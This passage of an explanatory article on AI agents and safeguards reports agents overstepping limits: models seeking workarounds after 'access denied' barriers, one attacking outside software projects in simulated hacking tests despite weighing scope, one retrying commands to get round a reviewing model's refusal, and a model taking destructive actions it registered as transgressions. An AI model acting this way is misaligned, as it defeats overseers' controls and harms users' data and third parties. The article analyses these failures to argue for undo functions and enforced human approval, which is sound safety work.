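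Sol may have needed several steps of reasoning to arrive at those other machines. An agent that gave up after the first failed lookup would have done no harm. Reasoning helps an agent find ways around obstacles, including obstacles meant to stop it. OpenAI tested this directly by starting agents just after they met a barrier such as an "access denied" message. At the maximum reasoning setting, Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that might have blocked the attempts.

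OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked outside software projects that weren't part of the challenge, for example by submitting malicious code to them. The institute also examined Astra's reasoning in a subset of runs chosen because such behaviour was more likely there. Astra considered what was in scope in every one of these runs, but often went out of scope anyway.

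Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.

An agent can therefore foresee a problem and still go ahead. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by analysing the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5, its June 2026 model. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and its internal activity indicated that it represented these actions as transgressions at the time. In the forgotten chess puzzles, the network likewise contained the right answer but didn't act on it. More lookahead may do little to prevent such failures, because the agent already has the relevant information.

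### Undo, outside checks and approval

Developers can make an action reversible so that the agent's judgement matters less. Railway did this after the PocketOS incident. Abdelwahab writes that users now also have 48 hours to undo a deletion made through the API. The same mistake today would cause an interruption rather than the loss of a database.

An undo function has to be out of the agent's reach, though. In the Grigorev and PocketOS cases, the command that destroyed the data also destroyed backups stored with it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) proposes moving information and control from the agent to the filesystem, the part of a computer that stores and organises files. The filesystem would record and show what an agent has changed. This should be more reliable than a filter that blocks dangerous commands. An agent that can't use the usual delete command can delete the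 same files with a short Python program, but both methods go through the filesystem.

Nobody can take back a leaked password or an email that someone has read. A delay can help with some of these actions. If a program holds outgoing messages for ten minutes, a person can still cancel one, but this slows communication.

When an action can be neither undone nor delayed, the agent needs a check before it acts. The check should bring in information that the agent's own reasoning lacks, such as the current value of a variable, the list of files a command will delete, or the owner of a database. A second model can also review the command, as Auto-review does in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. In a test that began just after the reviewer had refused an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. But a second model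 may have learned from similar data and share the first one's blind spots, so its approval isn't an independent check.

A person can supply facts that no model has, but only if the agent waits for the answer. In the UK institute's tests, Astra often asked the user for permission, but in some runs it continued after receiving only automated messages. Software outside the model should therefore enforce the wait, for example by withholding credentials until a person approves the action.

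### When a check is worth the delay

Suppose an action is a serious mistake with probability p and the mistake costs L. A check catches a share d of such mistakes and costs c in time and delay. On average, the check is worth making if

p · d · L > c

Suppose an agent deletes storage volumes and picks the wrong one once in 1,000 times. This rate is invented, but similar to the rate of serious flags in OpenAI's replayed tasks. Losing a live database costs $50,000, or $500 if someone can restore it within 48 hours. Having a person check the deletion costs $5 and catches 80% of mistakes. Having the agent reason about it a second time costs 10 cents but catches only 20%, because the agent often repeats its first error.

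| Situation | Check | Average saving | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No undo | A person looks | $40 | $5 |
| No undo | The agent reasons again | $10 | $0.10 |
| 48-hour undo | A person looks | $0.40 | $5 |
| 48-hour undo | The agent reasons again | $0.10 | $0.10 |

Without an undo function, a second round of reasoning and a check by a person are both worthwhile. The second round saves a hundred times what it costs, but it shares blind spots with the first and still leaves $40 of the original $50 in expected losses. If a person then catches 80% of the remaining mistakes, that check saves another $32. With an undo function, asking a person costs more than it saves, so the agent can go ahead without asking.

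At these prices, a person should review any permanent deletion with more than a 1 in 8,000 chance of being a mistake. The threshold is higher when the deletion is urgent. If a failing server costs $100 a minute and the approver takes ten minutes to reply, waiting costs $1,000 and is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above about 2.5%.

The formula treats a loss of $50,000 as exactly 1,000 times as bad as a loss of $50. A small company that couldn't survive the larger loss should check more than the average loss alone would justify. The agent's estimate of p can also be wrong. An agent that mistakes a live database for a duplicate will rate its chance of error as tiny and skip the check when it is most needed. It is safer to base the decision to check on the kind of action and whether anyone can undo it, rather than on how confident the agent appears.

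### Agents that stop too often

An agent that asks for approval before every action would do very well on a test of avoiding damage, but few people would use it. Coding agents can issue dozens of commands a minute, and Adversa AI describes how users turned off the approval prompts because they were constantly interrupted. The company sells security, so it has an interest in emphasising the danger, but it estimates that disabled safeguards account for only about half of its nine cases.

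Asking too many questions also makes each answer less useful. Suppose the agent in the example asks about all 100 commands in a job, only one of which is a permanent deletion. The person starts approving without reading closely, catches 10% of mistakes, and spends 25 cents' worth of attention on each question. The questions then cost $25 and save $5, whereas asking only about the deletion would cost $5 and save $40.

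OpenAI tests whether agents ask permission when the task is clear and no policy requires approval, and it classifies such requests as a way of avoiding the task. Earlier models needed extra instructions to be cautious about overwriting data. OpenAI dropped these instructions for GPT-5.6 and trained the model to avoid damage while working more independently. The score for avoiding damage fell by 0.05 from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but the share of tasks done both correctly and safely stayed the same.

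Whether that was a good trade depends on what the additional mistakes destroyed. The scores treat all overwrites equally, but a user can restore a line of code from version control in seconds and may never recover the only copy of a dataset. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reported that OpenAI's planned response to the deleted home directories included new instructions for the model, extra safeguards in the surrounding software and guiding more users towards safer permission modes. A sandbox lets an agent work freely within a limited area and requires human approval only for actions that reach beyond it.
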